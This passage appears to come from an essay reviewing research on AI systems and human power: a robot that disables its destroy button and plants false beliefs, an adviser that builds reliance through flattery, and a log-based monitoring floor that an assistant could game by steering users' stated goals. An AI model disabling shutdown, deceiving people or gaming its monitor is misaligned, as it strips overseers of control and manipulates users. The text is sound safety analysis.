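Other derived behaviours are less reassuring. In an example with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually leaves the pause button working, unless people would press it too often or lose too much while the robot was paused. But for most settings it disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. They are not sure that such effects are undesirable, since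 the robot causes them only when they raise people's measured power. But a robot with a mistaken measure would behave the same way, and people would then have no way to destroy it.

The results depend on a model of how each person would act for every goal she might have. In the small examples, people either choose better actions more often than worse ones or choose the best action apart from occasional random errors. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the earlier version, adds habits, social norms and beliefs about other people. It also assumes that people expect the robot to take the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make binding promises, and they say it isn't meant to be realistic. The assumption may be useful for designing a robot, but an evaluator needs a realistic model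 to measure how much power people really have.

A robot that could influence the model might also benefit from making it inaccurate. If the model overestimated how well people understood a complicated control panel, the robot could score highly by giving them a panel they couldn't use. Heitzig and Potham warn of such "wishful thinking" and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

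### An adviser whose influence grows with use

An AI system that only gives advice may seem safe because people can ignore it. Oberman's model allows their willingness to ignore it to change. In each round the person follows the advice with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise carries out her own plan. Her reliance then changes:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. Flattery might have a high η.

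Oberman measures the person's power as the value she can guarantee, for each goal she might have, if she makes the best plan and the adviser sends the worst messages. He measures the adviser's power as how far it could move events from what would happen without it. He proves that as the person relies more on the adviser, her guaranteed value never rises for any goal and the adviser's power never falls. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything she might have done anyway, and that her own plan does not depend on the advice.

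That second assumption leaves out people who use advice critically. A driver who hears an unexpected direction might guess there is traffic ahead and choose another route herself. She can guarantee at least as much as someone who ignores the content of the advice, so Oberman's measure may overstate her loss.

In his smallest example, the person can do a hard task worth 1 to her or an easy substitute worth 0. On her own, she always does the hard task. The adviser can recommend the easy one, so her guaranteed value is 1 − ε per round and the adviser's power is ε. An adviser that always recommended the hard task would leave her with the full value of 1, but her guarantee would still be only 1 − ε, because she could not fully resist if the adviser changed its recommendation. This follows a republican idea of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will,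 even if they never do.

The adviser in the example earns approval of 1 for an ordinary answer and 0.9 for one that builds reliance, because that answer is slightly less useful. But reliance raises approval by ε in every later round. Each reliance-building answer closes 1 percent of the gap to complete reliance, and reliance doesn't fade during a session. The discount factor is 0.95. A reset after each session returns ε to 0.

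Building reliance in the first round therefore costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the approval in each later round. The discounted gain is:

- fifteen rounds: 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097
- sixteen rounds: 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁵) = 0.102

So the optimal adviser never builds reliance in fifteen-round sessions but does in sixteen-round ones. The harm at sixteen rounds is tiny, since the adviser builds reliance only once, raising ε only to 0.01. Without resets, it would keep building reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice 47 percent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would stop at about 90 percent.

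The threshold depends on invented numbers. If building reliance reduced the reward by 0.05 instead of 0.1, the incentive would begin at seven rounds. If it reduced the reward by 0.2, there would be no incentive for any number of rounds. Nobody seems to have estimated these quantities for a real adviser. More generally, the same reward can produce different behaviour when the relationship lasts longer, so a test in short sessions may not predict what an assistant with a long memory will do.

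Oberman also compares safeguards. Checking the person's reliance once, before deployment, does not work, because the adviser can increase it afterwards. A cap on reliance limits how much of her guarantee she can lose. Short sessions remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance, but they don't limit how much a persuasive adviser could build within one session. Neither a cap nor short sessions can reverse what has already happened, such as a permanent change the person made on bad advice or the fading of her skills.

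### A floor computed from logs

An overseer of a real system can't observe a person's guaranteed value or what she would do for every possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a quantity that needs only records of interactions. It is a second floor on goal revelation, the number of bits that events reveal about what a person wanted, and unlike their floor from individual power it allows goals to overlap. It uses two rates:

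- p is how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing.
- q is how often the same events would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list of candidates.

The floor is then

p log₂ (p/q) + (1 − p) log₂ [(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Suppose there are 20 candidate goals and each interaction satisfies two of them on average, so q is 10 percent.

| Success rate p | Floor |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.97 bits |
| 50% | 0.74 bits |
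| 10% | 0 bits |
| 0% | 0.15 bits |

A fall in success from 80 to 50 percent would lower the floor by more than half. Below 10 percent, the floor rises again, because consistent failure also reveals something about what people wanted, so an overseer also has to check the success rate.

The floor can also fall while people succeed more often. If p rose to 90 percent but q rose to 50 percent, the floor would drop from 1.97 to 0.53 bits. Much of what people wanted would then happen whatever they were trying to do. Whether this change is a loss depends on whether one cares about their control or only about the results.

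Calculating the floor requires labelling each interaction with the candidate goals that the events satisfied and the goal that the user was pursuing. A program can often supply the first label, for instance by checking whether a file exists. The user's goal is harder to label. Users could state their goals at the start, but a labeller who guesses them afterwards from what happened will overcount successes. Somebody must also choose the list of candidate goals and decide where one interaction ends and the next begins.

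The formula assumes that every candidate goal is equally common, which is rarely true of real users. Suppose 80 percent of users want the same one of 20 goals, and the system produces that result for everyone, whatever they ask. Then p is 80 percent and q is 5 percent, so the formula gives 2.75 bits, although the users have no influence. Giving each goal equal weight when calculating both rates corrects this, lowering p to 5 percent and the floor to 0, but each rare goal then needs enough records of its own. Even with equally common goals, 400 interactions with a success rate of 50 percent leave a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the floor could be from about 0.59 to 0.90 bits.

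Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the floor for monitoring and advise against training a system to raise it, because rewarding a system on its own measurement makes that measurement unreliable. For example, an assistant could raise p by persuading people to state goals that it finds easy to meet. The logs would then show more success even though people had given up their original goals.
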